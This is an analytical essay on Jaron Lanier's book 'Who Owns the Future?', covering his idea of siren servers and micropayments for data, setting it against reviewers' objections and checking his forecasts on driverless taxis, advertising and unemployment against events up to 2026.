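# Jaron Lanier's "Who Owns the Future?": siren servers and paying people for data

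## The book and its claim that data is unpaid human work

*Who Owns the Future?* (2013) is a book by the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier about who gets the money in an economy that runs on networked computers. Lanier argues that the owners of the biggest networks grow rich on data that ordinary people supply for free, and that not paying for data will ruin the middle class as software takes over more kinds of work. He wants a network that pays people a very small sum, a micropayment, each time somebody uses information that came from them.

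Lanier made his name in virtual reality and founded VPL Research, the first company to sell virtual reality products. He is also a composer and professional musician, and musicians were the first people he saw lose a living to the web. Knies (2014), in *Jaron Lanier Wins German Book Trade’s Peace Prize*, gives his post at Microsoft Research as "interdisciplinary scientist". Lanier writes as an industry insider. In his speech *High tech peace will need a new kind of humanism*, he said that he and his friends had sold a start-up to Google and that he likes big technology companies.

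Lanier's previous book, *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), outlined much of the later argument. The Los Angeles Times (2010) placed him in the school of Ted Nelson, the network pioneer whose Project Xanadu would let people post work online and get paid for it. Lanier said in an interview that year (Publishers Weekly, *PW Profiles Jaron Lanier*, 2010) that as machines take over physical work, the remaining work looks more and more like creative work, so what happens to musicians and journalists today would sooner or later happen to everybody. *Who Owns the Future?* developed that remark into an economic theory that covered finance, insurance and retail as well as music.

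### Giving up on free information

Lanier had helped to spread the opposite view. Many of the people who shaped the early web took their slogan "Information wants to be free" to mean that anyone should be able to copy songs and articles without paying. Lanier told Smithsonian magazine, in *What Turned Jaron Lanier Against the Web?*, that he had been "an early advocate of making information free". He told Been (2013), in *Jaron Lanier wants to build a new middle class on micropayments*, that he and his friends had expected journalism to become something more open than newspapers, with fewer middlemen.

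He says "empirical results" changed his mind. Once recordings were free, stars still had their concert tours, but less prominent workers such as session players and studio staff did not. The musicians he knew came to organise a benefit every week for somebody who had fallen ill without insurance. He told Been that his circle had missed "how much power would accrue to the people with the biggest computers". The companies that routed journalists' and musicians' work to audiences got the money, leaving its creators with reputation. Nicholas Carr, who reviewed the book for *Nature* and posted part of the review on his blog Rough Type, described the error as mistaking free information for freedom.

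Friends' misfortunes are weak evidence about a whole industry, so Lanier also looked for musicians who made a living by promoting themselves online. He told the interviewer for Salon's *Jaron Lanier* that, by his own informal count, the American total was in the low hundreds. A critic at the technology blog Techdirt replied in *Jaron Lanier And Gobbledygook Economics* that employment in music and film had recently reached a record, and that the old record labels had also left most musicians with nothing. The reply has some force, because the musical middle class whose loss Lanier describes was real but never included most musicians.

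### From a translator's sentence to a shrinking economy

Lanier's argument starts with the claim that people are "the only sources or destinations of information". A program can translate or drive only because somebody collected records of what people did.

Lanier's favourite example is machine translation. The services of the time gathered an enormous number of passages that human translators had already put into Spanish, searched them for phrases like the one to be translated, and assembled what he calls "a collage of previous translations". Most users, he says, imagine instead that a clever machine has learned Spanish. Neural networks have since replaced the systems he was describing, but they still depend on human work because they learn from text that people wrote and translated.

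Lanier argues that a machine translation service still needs new work from human translators even after it has been built. News and slang keep changing, he says, so the operators have to scan millions of fresh human translations every day. If he is right, translators are still doing necessary work for a service that is supposed to have made them obsolete.

Lanier next argues that such data is worth money. He uses the term "siren server" for a dominant computer operation that gathers data, often without paying for it, and analyses it to its own advantage. In a chapter reprinted in Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth*, he observes that investors will happily value a siren server at tens of billions of dollars but cannot imagine that the people who supply the data are worth anything.

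This is a good point, but the investors have an answer. A collection of data can be worth billions while any one person's part of it is worth almost nothing, because the service would run just as well without that person. Engineers and machines also add value to the raw data. So the company's price shows that the data is valuable in bulk, but not how much a translator should be paid for a single sentence.

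In his third step, Lanier calls value "off the books" when people create it and others use it without any payment or record in a ledger. He applies this to his own readers in the introduction, which appears in Gizmodo's *Jaron Lanier wants you to get money for your Instagram photos*. A reader who gets the book free might praise it online, which could earn both the reader and Lanier some goodwill, but that benefit is "unreliable and perishable". The translator is in the same position, except that the company running the service earns real money from the value and records it in a ledger.

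Lanier concludes that as software takes over manufacturing, transport and medicine, more of what people contribute to the economy will take the form of data. He imagines robots performing heart surgery. They would still learn from surgeons and patients, but the surgeons might end up in the position recording musicians are in now. If nobody pays for data, a growing share of human effort drops out of recorded income, and eventually even the owners of the big computers suffer, because they need customers with money to spend. He writes that society could survive the ruin of musicians, journalists and photographers, but not if the same thing also happened in transport, office work, education and health care.

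Earlier waves of automation destroyed jobs and created others. Lanier argues that this one is worse because earlier societies chose to pay people for the new roles. Driving a car is easier and more pleasant than managing horses, he told Salon's interviewer, and people could have decided that it did not deserve a wage. Instead, they followed a "social contract" under which pleasant work still counted as work. The Techdirt critic found this absurd in *Jaron Lanier's Ignorance Of History, Basic Economics And Efficiency Is Getting Ridiculous*, arguing that employers paid drivers because they wanted things driven.

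The critic's version of the history seems right, but demand secures a wage only when workers can withhold their work. A driver who isn't paid can stay home, but a translator can't withhold sentences that are already online. This part of Lanier's case doesn't depend on the social contract.

Techdirt also complains that Lanier confuses price with value. Air costs nothing and everyone needs it, and computers have become cheaper and far more useful at the same time. Users of free services also get something in return, such as hosting, software and easy contact with friends. Lanier doesn't deny these benefits, but replies that they are informal, like the favours that keep people going in a slum, and that nobody can raise children or get through an illness on them.

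Lanier and his critic both think that a lot of real value carries no price, and Lanier's complaint depends on this. They disagree about whether it is a problem. The critic does weaken Lanier's claim that the economy is "shrinking", because people can be better off while recorded sales fall. Lanier told Smithsonian's interviewer that taking value off the books means "you're actually shrinking the economy". In a talk at Harvard two years after the book, he made the much more defensible claim that "we gradually artificially shrink the economy on paper", according to the Shorenstein Center's summary, *Jaron Lanier* (2015).

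Even on paper, the growth Lanier promises depends on charging for things that are now free, as well as on paying people who now get nothing. National accounts add up the value of final goods and services. If Google paid translators out of its advertising income, money would move from Google to the translators and the total would stay the same. The total would rise only if somebody also started paying for the translations. Lanier does want that, since in his scheme people pay one another for what they use.

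### Kodak and Instagram

The book's best-known passage compares two photography companies, Kodak and Instagram. Kodak once employed more than 140,000 people and was worth $28 billion. It was bankrupt by 2012, when Facebook bought Instagram, which Lanier calls "the new face of digital photography", for $1 billion. Instagram had thirteen employees. Lanier asks where the jobs went, and answers that Instagram's value came from the millions of users who contributed to the network without pay, not from anything extraordinary about its employees.

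A year before the book, Photo Editor's *Instagram Joins the Brownie as the Next Great Photography Disruptor* (2012) made the same comparison between Kodak and Instagram, but gave Kodak 120,000 employees instead of 140,000. It also explained, as Lanier does not in this passage, that a software start-up could reach the whole world without building infrastructure or training a workforce because it could use existing internet services. Instagram's thirteen people needed other companies' phones, networks and data centres, and those companies had employees too.

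In *How many people were employed in the taking of this picture?*, the TechnoLlama blogger, who admits to not having read the book, objects to the comparison between Kodak and Instagram. The post argues that Kodak was replaced by a long list of manufacturers, including makers of memory cards, phones, chips and printers, rather than by Instagram. The four memory-card specialists on the list employed 12,000 people in total, and Fujifilm, Kodak's old rival in film, employed 35,274. These figures fall well short of 140,000, but they leave out the phone makers, and nobody can say how many of those companies' workers to count as working in photography. They are still enough to show that thirteen is the wrong number to compare with Kodak's payroll.

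Lanier's sentence also combines Kodak's payroll as a conglomerate with roughly its market value years later, when it had become a photography company. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Disassembling Kodak*, which draws on the company's annual reports, puts the peak at 145,000 employees in 1988, with 40% of them outside the United States. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) dates Kodak's market value of more than $26 billion to 1996. By then Kodak had sold its copier and drug businesses, which had made up over two-fifths of its sales in 1991, and spun off its chemicals subsidiary.

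The timing also weakens the comparison with Instagram. Kodak was down to 86,000 employees by 1998, according to The Week's *The rise and fall of Kodak*. Worldwide sales of digital cameras reached a million a year only in 1999, and Instagram did not yet exist. Some of the workers Kodak lost had changed employers when it sold their divisions. The later collapse was real, and Kodak had only 18,800 employees just before its bankruptcy, but a photo-sharing network had little to do with most of the decline.

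The comparison is better defended as an illustration of a trend than as an accurate match between the two firms. *Enjoy the Rules*, a review of the book in The New Inquiry, argues that critics who object that the firms are different kinds of company have missed the point. Lanier's subject is the trend in revenue per employee, which General Motors and Google would illustrate just as well.

Kodak had sales of $17 billion in the late 1980s, or about $117,000 per employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kodak Missed the Big Picture in Electronics*. Instagram is a poor comparison on that ratio because Facebook was paying for what it might become. Lanier's own numbers lend themselves to comparing company value per employee instead, which was $200,000 at Kodak and about $77 million at Instagram. That gap mostly reflects how young Instagram was. Older technology companies do hire, and the Progressive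 Policy Institute found that Amazon reached 100,000 employees in 17 years, while Kodak took 65.

Even if the trend is real, rising revenue per employee is also what economists call productivity growth, which they usually welcome. Techdirt quotes the economist Donald Boudreaux, who rewrote Lanier's passage with farming in place of Kodak. Agriculture once employed 90 percent of the population and now employs about one percent, and the other 89 percent found other work. The headcounts alone are therefore not enough to support Lanier's argument. It also requires that Instagram's users are doing the work Kodak's employees used to do. Lanier says something close to this in an interview with Salon, where he claims that about as many people keep the system going as before, but without salaries or pensions.

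The claim that Instagram's users are unpaid workers is hard to accept as it stands. Kodak's customers also took their own pictures, and they paid for the film. An Instagram user seems more like one of those customers than like a worker in a film factory. Unlike Kodak's customers, though, Instagram's users supply part of the product, because their pictures attract other users. Translators are a much stronger example, because they did skilled work that clients pay for, and the machine translation systems that use their work compete with them for jobs.

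### Reception

In his New York Times column *Will Digital Networks Ruin Us?* (2014), Joe Nocera called *Who Owns the Future?* the most important book he had read in 2013 and praised it for connecting unemployment, surveillance and the loss of privacy in one theory. The book also won the trade category of the Goldsmith Book Prize (Goldsmith Awards, *2014 Winner, Goldsmith Book Prize*).

Accounts of the book often mention the 2014 Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, and the *Who Owns the Future* page of Jaron Lanier's website says the award was "for" the book. The jury's wording suggests that the prize was for Lanier himself, though the book, published the year before, surely helped. *Peace Prize for Internet critic Jaron Lanier* (2014) quotes the jury as honouring "a true pioneer in the digital world", and DW's report *Jaron Lanier awarded* (2014) gives the reason as his "scientific approach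 to the dawning of the digital age".

Some reviewers strongly disliked the book. The New York Journal of Books reviewer found it "maddening to read, and ultimately unsatisfying", resorted to skimming, and called micropayments for all information "thoroughly unworkable". More often, reviewers accepted Lanier's complaint but doubted the remedy. Salon's interviewer ranked the book among the best sceptical works on the online world and said that the diagnosis mattered more than the hoped-for cure. The New Inquiry's reviewer, who had defended the Kodak passage, thought the payment scheme "utterly unworkable" and asked why governments should not just tax the people who have the money. Lanier was less sure of the scheme than some of these critics assumed. He told his audience in Frankfurt that paying the translators was "only an idea to be tested" and "might very well turn out to be untenable".

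## How siren servers concentrate wealth, and how the forecasts have fared

Many of the reviewers who doubted Lanier's remedy accepted his account of where the money goes, which relies on the idea of the siren server. He named it after Homer's sirens, who lured sailors with their singing, though he says the real danger was the sailors' own failure to think straight. In *Who Owns the Future?* he writes that siren servers are characterized by "narcissism, hyperamplified risk aversion, and extreme information asymmetry".

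Information asymmetry means the operators know a great deal about everyone else, who know very little about them. Risk aversion means the operators keep the gains and leave the possible losses to others. Lanier seems to use "narcissism" to mean that the operators judge a network by what it does for them and forget that they live in the economy they are rearranging.

### From free data to other people's risk

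Once the operators have gathered their data, often for free, they analyse it on the most powerful computers available. They keep the results secret because an advantage disappears once everyone has it. If a financial firm let anybody buy into its mathematical "sure thing", Lanier argues, investors would copy the scheme until it paid nothing. He grants that a single firm exploiting an odd price movement may do some good by evening it out, but problems start when many firms chase the same movement and their computers react to one another.

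The operators then use what they have learned. Lanier told Been that Amazon tracks everyone's prices, even those of small independent shops. A shop that gives a book away gains no customers, because Amazon will give the book away too. Google offers advertisers a prediction of which options are most likely to steer a person who sees them.

Finally, siren servers pass their risk to other people. Banks did this by bundling mortgages into securities and selling them, and online services do it through user agreements that few people read. Lanier parodies these agreements with a contract for a children's lemonade stand, in which an imaginary company called StreetBook may change any term at any time and accepts no liability.

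The Verge's 2013 review of the book praises the joke and then uses it against Lanier. The reviewer had read contracts much like StreetBook's, but from traditional, pre-digital media companies. He concludes that Lanier's view of the older capitalism is "more than a little bit gauzy", and notes that the middle-class life it offered went mostly to white people. The objection is fair, because powerful companies were pushing risk onto weaker partners long before they had server farms. Lanier therefore has to show that computers made the practice worse.

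### An insurer that covers only healthy people

Lanier's best example is insurance. He had consulted for some of the largest American insurers as they began to use networks. In a 2011 talk that the online magazine Edge published as *The Local-Global Flip*, he said that insurers with enough data wanted to "just insure the people who won't need the insurance" and no longer wanted to manage risk.

Suppose 1,000 people need health insurance for a year. The care of 900 of them will cost $1,000 each and that of the other 100 will cost $20,000 each, for a total of $2.9 million. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart has to charge everyone at least $2,900. A rival with better data insures only the 900, at $1,500 each. It collects $1.35 million, pays out $900,000 and keeps $450,000. The other 100 people's care still costs $2 million, which the patients, their families, hospitals or taxpayers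 have to pay.

The 900 healthy customers also benefit. Each pays $1,400 less than the shared premium, and their combined saving of $1.26 million is far more than the insurer's profit. This helps to explain why siren servers are popular, since most people who deal with this insurer get a bargain and the people who pay for it aren't its customers.

Lanier compares such an insurer to Maxwell's demon, a creature that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined at a tiny door between two chambers. The demon lets hot molecules through one way and cold molecules the other. If the sorting took no energy, the difference in temperature could drive a generator for ever. The demon can't exist, because telling hot molecules from cold ones takes energy and gives off heat. Lanier argues that the insurer's low-risk business is a similar illusion, since the uninsured still fall ill. In the example, medical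 costs come to $2.9 million with or without the sorting, and the computers are an extra expense.

The analogy to physics works as a description of the whole system, but it doesn't support Lanier's claim that the operators' plan "will always eventually backfire". If the insurer's owners ended up bearing a tenth of the $2 million through their taxes, they would pay $200,000 and still be $250,000 ahead. They would lose money only if their share rose above 22.5 percent, and hardly any company is big enough for that.

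Lawmakers can also forbid the sorting without requiring anyone to pay for data. Since 2014, American law has barred most health insurers from turning people away or charging them more because they are ill.

### Network effects and the local-global flip

Lanier's answer to the arithmetic is that siren servers do become that big. He divides the network effects behind their growth into "rewarding" and "punishing" ones. Rewarding effects attract users, as when each new member makes a social network more useful to the others. Punishing effects make it hard for users to leave.

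His example of a punishing effect is Google's advertising auction, in which companies bid to appear beside the results for a search word. A business that stops bidding can be sure that its closest competitor will get the place, whereas a business that gave up a billboard couldn't know whether a competitor or an unrelated company would take it. Wal-Mart had a similar hold over its suppliers. It used real-time data to work out what could be made and moved where, and who would buy it at what price. Once manufacturers had arranged their work around Wal-Mart's information, leaving was a serious risk, and the system was very hard for another retailer to copy.

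Lanier uses the term "local-global flip" for the point at which a company running a siren server grows so large that it shapes its surroundings instead of adapting to them. While the company is small, the rest of the world can absorb the costs it creates. After the flip, nobody outside is left to absorb them, so they come back to the company. Lanier compares such a company to a central planner in a communist state, and thinks it becomes stupid for the same reason.

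In Lanier's account, Wal-Mart's shoppers first got lower prices, but later their own job prospects got worse. He argues that the savings didn't make up for the lost work, because saving money is as good as earning it only for people who already have enough. Wal-Mart eventually made its own customers poorer, he says, and more upmarket shops such as Target began to do better.

There is little evidence for this story. Lanier says only that "it has often been claimed" that Wal-Mart reduced its customers' job prospects, and the company is still among the largest in the world by revenue. Wal-Mart also differs from the insurer. It used data to cut the real cost of making and moving goods, as Lanier acknowledges, while the insurer only shifted costs from one group of people to another. He even credits Wal-Mart with helping to keep China's rise peaceful. Lanier calls both companies siren servers,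 which makes it hard to tell whether a given siren server is shrinking the economy or enlarging it and sharing the gains badly.

The 2008 financial crisis fits the flip much better. Banks thought they could pass bad mortgage risk into the wider financial system, but they made up that system, so the losses returned to them. Governments then rescued many of the banks, and the rescues passed the risk on again.

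### Bell curves and winners who take all

Lanier wants incomes to follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Siren servers instead produce winner-take-all markets, in which a few people get nearly everything. The servers are themselves winners of such markets, and they create smaller ones among their users, such as musicians competing for attention on a video site.

Lanier objects to winner-take-all markets partly because they magnify the effects of luck. Luck plays some part in every contest, so two singers of almost equal talent may finish first and tenth by chance. They would earn about the same if incomes followed a bell curve, but in a winner-take-all market one becomes rich and the other needs a day job, which makes income a less reliable measure of talent. He also objects on political grounds, telling Been that middle-class people together need enough money to outspend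 any elite, or neither democracy nor a market economy will survive.

The argument about luck is good, but the history is oversimplified. Incomes in rich countries didn't form a true bell curve even in the 1950s, because there was always a long tail of high earners. Lanier is also unclear about what is replacing the bell curve. In the Edge talk he feared a "U-shaped society", with many people at both ends, but a winner-take-all market has hardly anyone at the top.

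Lanier's account of cause and effect is a bigger problem. *Who Owns the Future? Not the Middle Class*, a post on a Princeton University technology policy blog, argues that he is wrong to blame the internet for the middle class's troubles. Its author hadn't finished the book, but the dates support the objection, since income inequality in the United States began to widen around 1980, when almost nobody was online. Lanier did mention other causes in the Edge talk, including limits to growth and the rise of China, India and Brazil. Networks may well have made an existing trend worse, but that is a weaker claim than the one he usually makes.

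### How far the idea stretches

Lanier counts social networks, search engines, online shops, insurers and investment funds as siren servers, as well as intelligence agencies and election campaigns. Rob Lucas, reviewing the book for New Left Review, gives a clear and mostly sympathetic summary of the theory but calls its extension to states and political campaigns "surely a case of conceptual overstretch".

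Lucas is right about states. An intelligence agency gathers data and keeps its analysis secret, so it has the information asymmetry. But a state can't easily pass risk to others, because it usually ends up bearing theirs. In the insurance example, taxpayers may well pay for the 100 patients whom the insurer turned away.

Lanier describes Craigslist, the classified advertising site, as modest and ethical, and says it passed up chances to spy on its users. But it took away the advertisements that had paid for local newspapers, so he still counts it as a siren server, with "a tragic quality". He concludes that siren servers can do harm without anyone intending it. He told Been that the people who own one of the biggest computers gain power unexpectedly and don't notice who is getting hurt. If Craigslist hadn't taken the advertisements, some other site would have.

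This humane view of the industry is probably accurate, but it undermines Lanier's definition of a siren server. A site that declines to spy on people has little secret analysis to exploit, and Craigslist hurt newspapers mainly by offering a cheaper and more convenient service. If Craigslist is a siren server anyway, then secret data can't cause the damage in every case, and paying people for their data wouldn't have saved the newspapers.

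Lanier also gives little space to people who gain from the big networks. The review in Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that he doesn't discuss the many small booksellers who reach distant customers through Amazon. His general answer to such examples is that some people do build careers on these services, but too few to make a middle class. He supports this claim about numbers mostly with the challenge "show me".

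### Taxi and truck drivers

Lanier's forecasts are hard to score because their dates are loose or missing. In the Edge talk he said that driverless vehicles would put cab and truck drivers out of work for good, "this century at the very least", and probably early in the century. He also expected a contest between robot taxis and computer-assisted human drivers to come to a head in about ten years, or around 2021. In the book he predicted that driving jobs would "drain away" within a generation, though he thought drivers' unions and taxi licences would slow the change. He was blunter when he later told Been, "There won't be cabbies."

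Robot taxis arrived about when Lanier expected but took longer to spread. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened fully driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026, it was operating in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week that month, 50 percent more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Growth had slowed since the spring, and the September figure was only about 8 percent above April's peak. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

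Lanier also predicted that people would still have to watch over the machines, and he pictured a union driver riding along to press a failsafe button. Waymo's staff help remotely instead. Hubbard counts 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026 when a car stopped and got remote help, or about four for every hundred rides. Lanier was right that people would still have a role, but at that rate it will employ far fewer of them than taxi driving did.

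The effect on drivers is just starting to show. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo came to the city. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that Waymo is responsible, because other things were happening in Los Angeles, including protests that reduced even Waymo's own ridership in the summer of 2025.

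Taxi drivers had already lost ground to Uber, whose drivers were human. DigInsider's *The Future is Ours to Lose*, a blog post about the book, connects that fight with Lanier's passage on drivers. Uber fits his theory of siren servers very well, since a central computer sets the fares while the drivers supply the cars and bear the risk of a slow night. But it doesn't confirm his forecast, which was about automation.

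Taxis are also a small part of what Lanier had in mind. Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift*, which used census data from 2010 to 2014, estimated that a rapid change to driverless vehicles would probably eliminate more than four million American jobs. That total includes delivery, bus and heavy truck drivers, whom robot taxis don't replace. Lanier's forecast was for a generation, which won't end until the 2030s at the earliest, and it looks much stronger for taxis now than when he made it.

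### Advertising and printed toys

Lanier told Been that paying for online communication with advertising was "inherently self-destructive". Google can only sell advertisements for things that people still pay for, he argued, and networks keep making more things free. For example, he said that once 3D printers are good enough, people will print toys at home from files they copy without paying, as they did with music on the file-sharing service Napster. Toy companies will then have nothing to sell and no reason to advertise. He expected the same to happen in pharmaceuticals, transport and every other industry, until nobody was left to buy advertisements. He gave no date beyond "at some point".

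So far the opposite has happened. Google's advertising revenue rose from about $51 billion in 2013 to about $265 billion in 2024, according to its parent company's annual reports, and that of Facebook's owner, now Meta, rose from $7 billion to about $160 billion. Toy sales haven't fallen the way music sales did, either. Lego's annual revenue roughly tripled over the same years, from about 25 billion to 74 billion Danish kroner, even though plastic bricks ought to be among the easiest toys to print. Hobbyists do print toys at home, but most parents still buy them, since even with the file they would have to pay for a printer and plastic and wait hours for the toy to print.

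The advertising forecast depends on the other one, because Lanier expected advertising to collapse only after the advertisers' products had become free. More than a decade of growth rather than collapse counts against him. He could say that this stage hasn't come yet, but he gave no way to tell whether it was getting closer.

Lanier was more careful in the book. In a passage The Awl printed as *Advertising and The Future of the Less-Evil Internet*, he saw "no reason to expect" advertising "to disappear" and expected stylish advertising, like Apple's for the iPad launch, to remain central to any advanced economy. He was "a little less sanguine" about paid links, the part of the business that made Google rich.

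Another of his arguments about advertising has held up better. He asked how large a share of the economy advertising could ever be, since every free service competes for the same advertisers. In 2024, the combined advertising revenue of Google and Meta was still less than half a percent of the world's economic output. That is enough to support two enormous companies, but far too little to pay for everything people do online.

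### Mass unemployment

Lanier's largest forecast is "hyper-unemployment", followed by political and social chaos. In the book's introduction, reprinted in Policy Options as *The disruptive power of free* (2013), he says mass unemployment will probably come "if we go on as we are", meaning if people keep treating information as free. He doesn't think automation by itself has to put anyone out of work. He expects software to dominate the economy at some point this century, but allows that it may take longer. Publishers Weekly's review leaves out the condition about free information and describes the forecast as a future in which machines eliminate every industry from nursing to taxi driving.

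People have mostly gone on as they were, so the condition for Lanier's forecast has held, but mass unemployment hadn't followed by 2025. The American unemployment rate was about 7.5 percent when the book came out, in the aftermath of the financial crisis, and stayed between 4 and 5 percent throughout 2025. These figures count against reading the book as a warning about the next ten years. They are weak evidence about the rest of the century, because Lanier tied his forecast to machines that could do most kinds of work, and such machines weren't in general use during that period.

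The unemployment rate is also a poor test of one of the book's more immediate claims. In the chapter he and Dyson excerpted, Lanier describes employment as "hollowed out", with people finding either dead-end jobs at the bottom or elite jobs at the top. Musicians who lost their recording income mostly found other work, and a Los Angeles driver who earns less than before still has a job. Unemployment figures don't capture either loss of income, so a country could lose much of its middle class in the way Lanier describes while its unemployment rate stayed low.

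## How the payments would work, and the objections to them

Lanier's remedy for this loss of income is to pay people for their data. His rule, stated in the book's first chapter, is that people should get money for information gleaned from them "if that information turns out to be valuable". In one of his examples, a robot gets better at conversation because a computer has observed somebody talking. In another, a political campaign uses data about voters to target its message. Neither the talker nor the voters have done anything that most people would call work. Rob Lucas, in New Left Review, compares the rule to John Locke's idea that people own themselves and what they make. Lanier extends that ownership to the data people give off just by living.

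### Links that run both ways

A network can pay people for data only if it records where the data came from, and the web keeps no such record. Anyone can link to a page without its author finding out, or copy it, and later readers of the copy may not know who wrote it. In the Edge talk, Lanier said that copying throws away provenance, and that Google can exist partly because people then need a search engine to recover it.

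Lanier's alternative comes from Ted Nelson's Project Xanadu, which dates from the early 1960s. Xanadu would keep a single authoritative version of each file. People quoting the file would display that version inside their own document, with its context and owner still attached. Every link would be two-way, so a songwriter would always know who had linked to a song. Lucas points out that such a network would have less need of Google or Facebook, because the links would already show which documents mattered and who was in touch with whom.

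In a television interview, *Why Government Should Be Paying You for Your Information* (2013), Lanier applied the idea to finance. An investment firm can use a family's mortgage in a larger scheme without the family ever finding out. With two-way links, he said, homeowners could see who was using their mortgages and invest in those firms.

In *Jaron Lanier's Strange Fantasy*, a review for Reason, Jerry Brito (2013) quotes Lanier's promise that keeping track of origins will make the internet "faster and more efficient" and complains that Lanier doesn't explain how. The promise is doubtful, since the web is fast partly because companies store copies of popular videos close to the people who watch them. A network could keep these copies and still count them as one file for payment. But no link can stop somebody from retyping a paragraph or recording a song from a loudspeaker, so the scheme would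 still need something like copyright law.

### From a use to a payment

Once the network records where its data comes from, each use of a person's data would trigger a micropayment to them. If a dating service matches a couple with the help of an earlier couple's history, the earlier couple would get a little money. If a robot sews a dress at home, the designer would get paid, and in Dyson and Lanier's excerpt, a stylish customer might also earn a little by making the dress popular.

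The money would go from person to person, so people would also pay for what they use. The reviewer in The New Inquiry expected popular bloggers to profit, but many people with ordinary jobs to spend more on cat videos and guitar tabs than they earned from their data.

People would keep earning from their past contributions. When Been suggested that this sounded like the freelance economy the book warns against, Lanier agreed, but said that in his version "freelancing earns you not just income but also wealth". A translator would get "dribbles of royalties" for old sentences as long as translation programs used them. This is the design's most attractive feature, because royalties, unlike reputation, could support a translator through an illness.

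According to Lucas, the state would also guarantee everyone's identity so that the network could pay the right person. Prices would reflect supply and demand but also include a "legacy" component for past contributions, to steady markets when confidence falls. Nobody could personally approve thousands of tiny sales a day, so firms in a "decision-reduction" industry would sell help with the choices. People could also try out different styles of doing business, called economic "avatars", such as paying at once or by instalments. Risk pools of limited size would let members share losses without spreading them through the whole economy, as the banks did in 2008. After a person's death, the payments would go to the heirs and gradually dwindle.

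Lanier writes that prices "might be centrally regulated". Brito asks why a regulator would do better than earlier central planners, whose failures Lanier admits. The question is awkward for Lanier, who says the largest siren servers become stupid because they turn into central planners.

Brito also asks who should pay when one person shares another's message on Twitter, since the original author often benefits more than the person who shares it. When Been asked Lanier almost the same question about sharing a newspaper article, Lanier answered that the payments would be "person-to-person" but did not say which person would pay. Translation is an easy case because the customer wants the translation and the sources helped to make it. On a social network both people often benefit, so a record of who used what doesn't settle which of them should pay.

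### What a phrase would earn

An invented example shows how small the payments could be. Suppose that in one year a service uses a translator's phrase in 40,000 translations and charges customers $0.001 for each. It takes in $40 and passes on 30 percent, or $12, to its sources. If 60 sources share that equally, the translator receives $0.20 for the phrase.

To make $30,000 a year, the translator would need 150,000 phrases that each earned twenty cents a year. Writing them would take only 375 working days, at 2,000 words a day and five words to a phrase. But a phrase that customers need 40,000 times a year is probably an ordinary one that thousands of people have already translated. If 6,000 sources share the $12, each gets a fifth of a cent. A rare legal term might have only one source, who would keep the whole share, but at 100 uses a year that comes to three cents.

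The money has to come from customers, however the sources divide it. Paying 100,000 translators $30,000 each would take $3 billion a year. If 30 percent of revenue went to sources, customers would have to pay $10 billion. At a tenth of a cent each, that means 10 trillion translations a year, or more than three a day for every person on earth. Giving the sources all the revenue would reduce the number to 3 trillion but leave nothing to run the service. Keeping the 30 percent share and charging one cent would reduce it to 1 trillion, if people who now translate for free were willing to pay.

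The other way to reach an income is to collect payments for many kinds of data at once. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* describes "billions of little instances" of negligible payment that could add up to a basic income. Brito is sceptical, and calculates that Instagram's users would have received $28 each if they had shared the company's entire sale price. Lanier replies to such calculations that the economy would grow once people charged for information. That could raise the total, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

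### Why not levees, and who would go first

Lanier uses the word "levee" for any arrangement that shields middle-class incomes from market swings. By Brito's account, Lanier's examples include union membership, taxi medallions, academic tenure, cosmetology licences and copyright. In *Who Owns the Future?* Lanier writes that levees "worked well enough to preserve middle classes", and that without them capitalism would probably have decayed into rule by the rich.

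Lanier still wants something better, because levees depend on people deciding whom to protect. That makes them "a little conspiratorial", he says, and conspiracy attracts corruption. Organised crime infiltrated unions and laundered money through music royalties. Levees also make enemies of the rich, who see them as obstacles to efficiency, and of ordinary people who don't have one. Lucas adds that Lanier doubts governments can keep up with technology well enough to regulate it, and so would build the protection into the network itself.

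A universal payment system would remove the unfairness of protecting only guild members, but it would still tempt people to cheat. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician with using automated accounts to play songs billions of times and collect more than $10 million in royalties. Lanier's network would create a similar opportunity for fraud wherever using someone's data triggered a payment.

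Lanier imagines a peaceful transition in which people try the new system voluntarily. According to Lucas, Lanier considers computer enthusiasts, start-ups, governments and the siren servers as possible founders, and seems to lean towards a group of siren servers acting together. Lanier thinks they might agree to this because they need customers with money. A single company that paid for data would have higher costs than its rivals, so they would probably have to move as a group. But if the largest companies agreed on what to pay everyone else, they would be forming a cartel, and they might well choose to pay very little.

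In the television interview, Lanier compared the change to the American Midwest, where people once got land for free and later bought and sold it. But settlers who had received free land stood to gain from a market in it, whereas companies that now get data for free would have to start paying. Lanier admitted that the transition would take "political genius" and some luck. He had told Edge that it might take a century from Nelson's 1960 proposal for anyone to seriously try the idea.

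### Cab drivers, Wikipedia and milk

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, raised two objections in his Washington Post review of the book. The first was that he could see no case for paying royalties to cab drivers who lost their jobs to self-driving cars unless they had helped to make the cars' maps.

Lanier replied that maps go out of date. Potholes appear, towns change their traffic rules, and somebody has to notice, perhaps a cyclist or a person wearing a camera. Only a few people would supply each update, so he expected it to be worth more per bit than people would now imagine. He said the cabbies were "irrelevant" and would "have to be doing other things".

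This doesn't answer Morozov's objection, which was about the drivers. Lanier gives a reason to think that self-driving cars will keep needing human data, but a former driver would have no better claim to the pothole money than anyone else with a bicycle. By Lanier's own account, the updates are valuable because few people supply them, so they can't replace the incomes of everyone who used to drive.

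He could have given a better answer, because self-driving cars learn from recordings of human driving as well as from maps. Tesla trains its software partly on recordings from its customers' cars, and Lanier's scheme would presumably pay those customers. It still wouldn't pay a cab driver whose car made no recordings.

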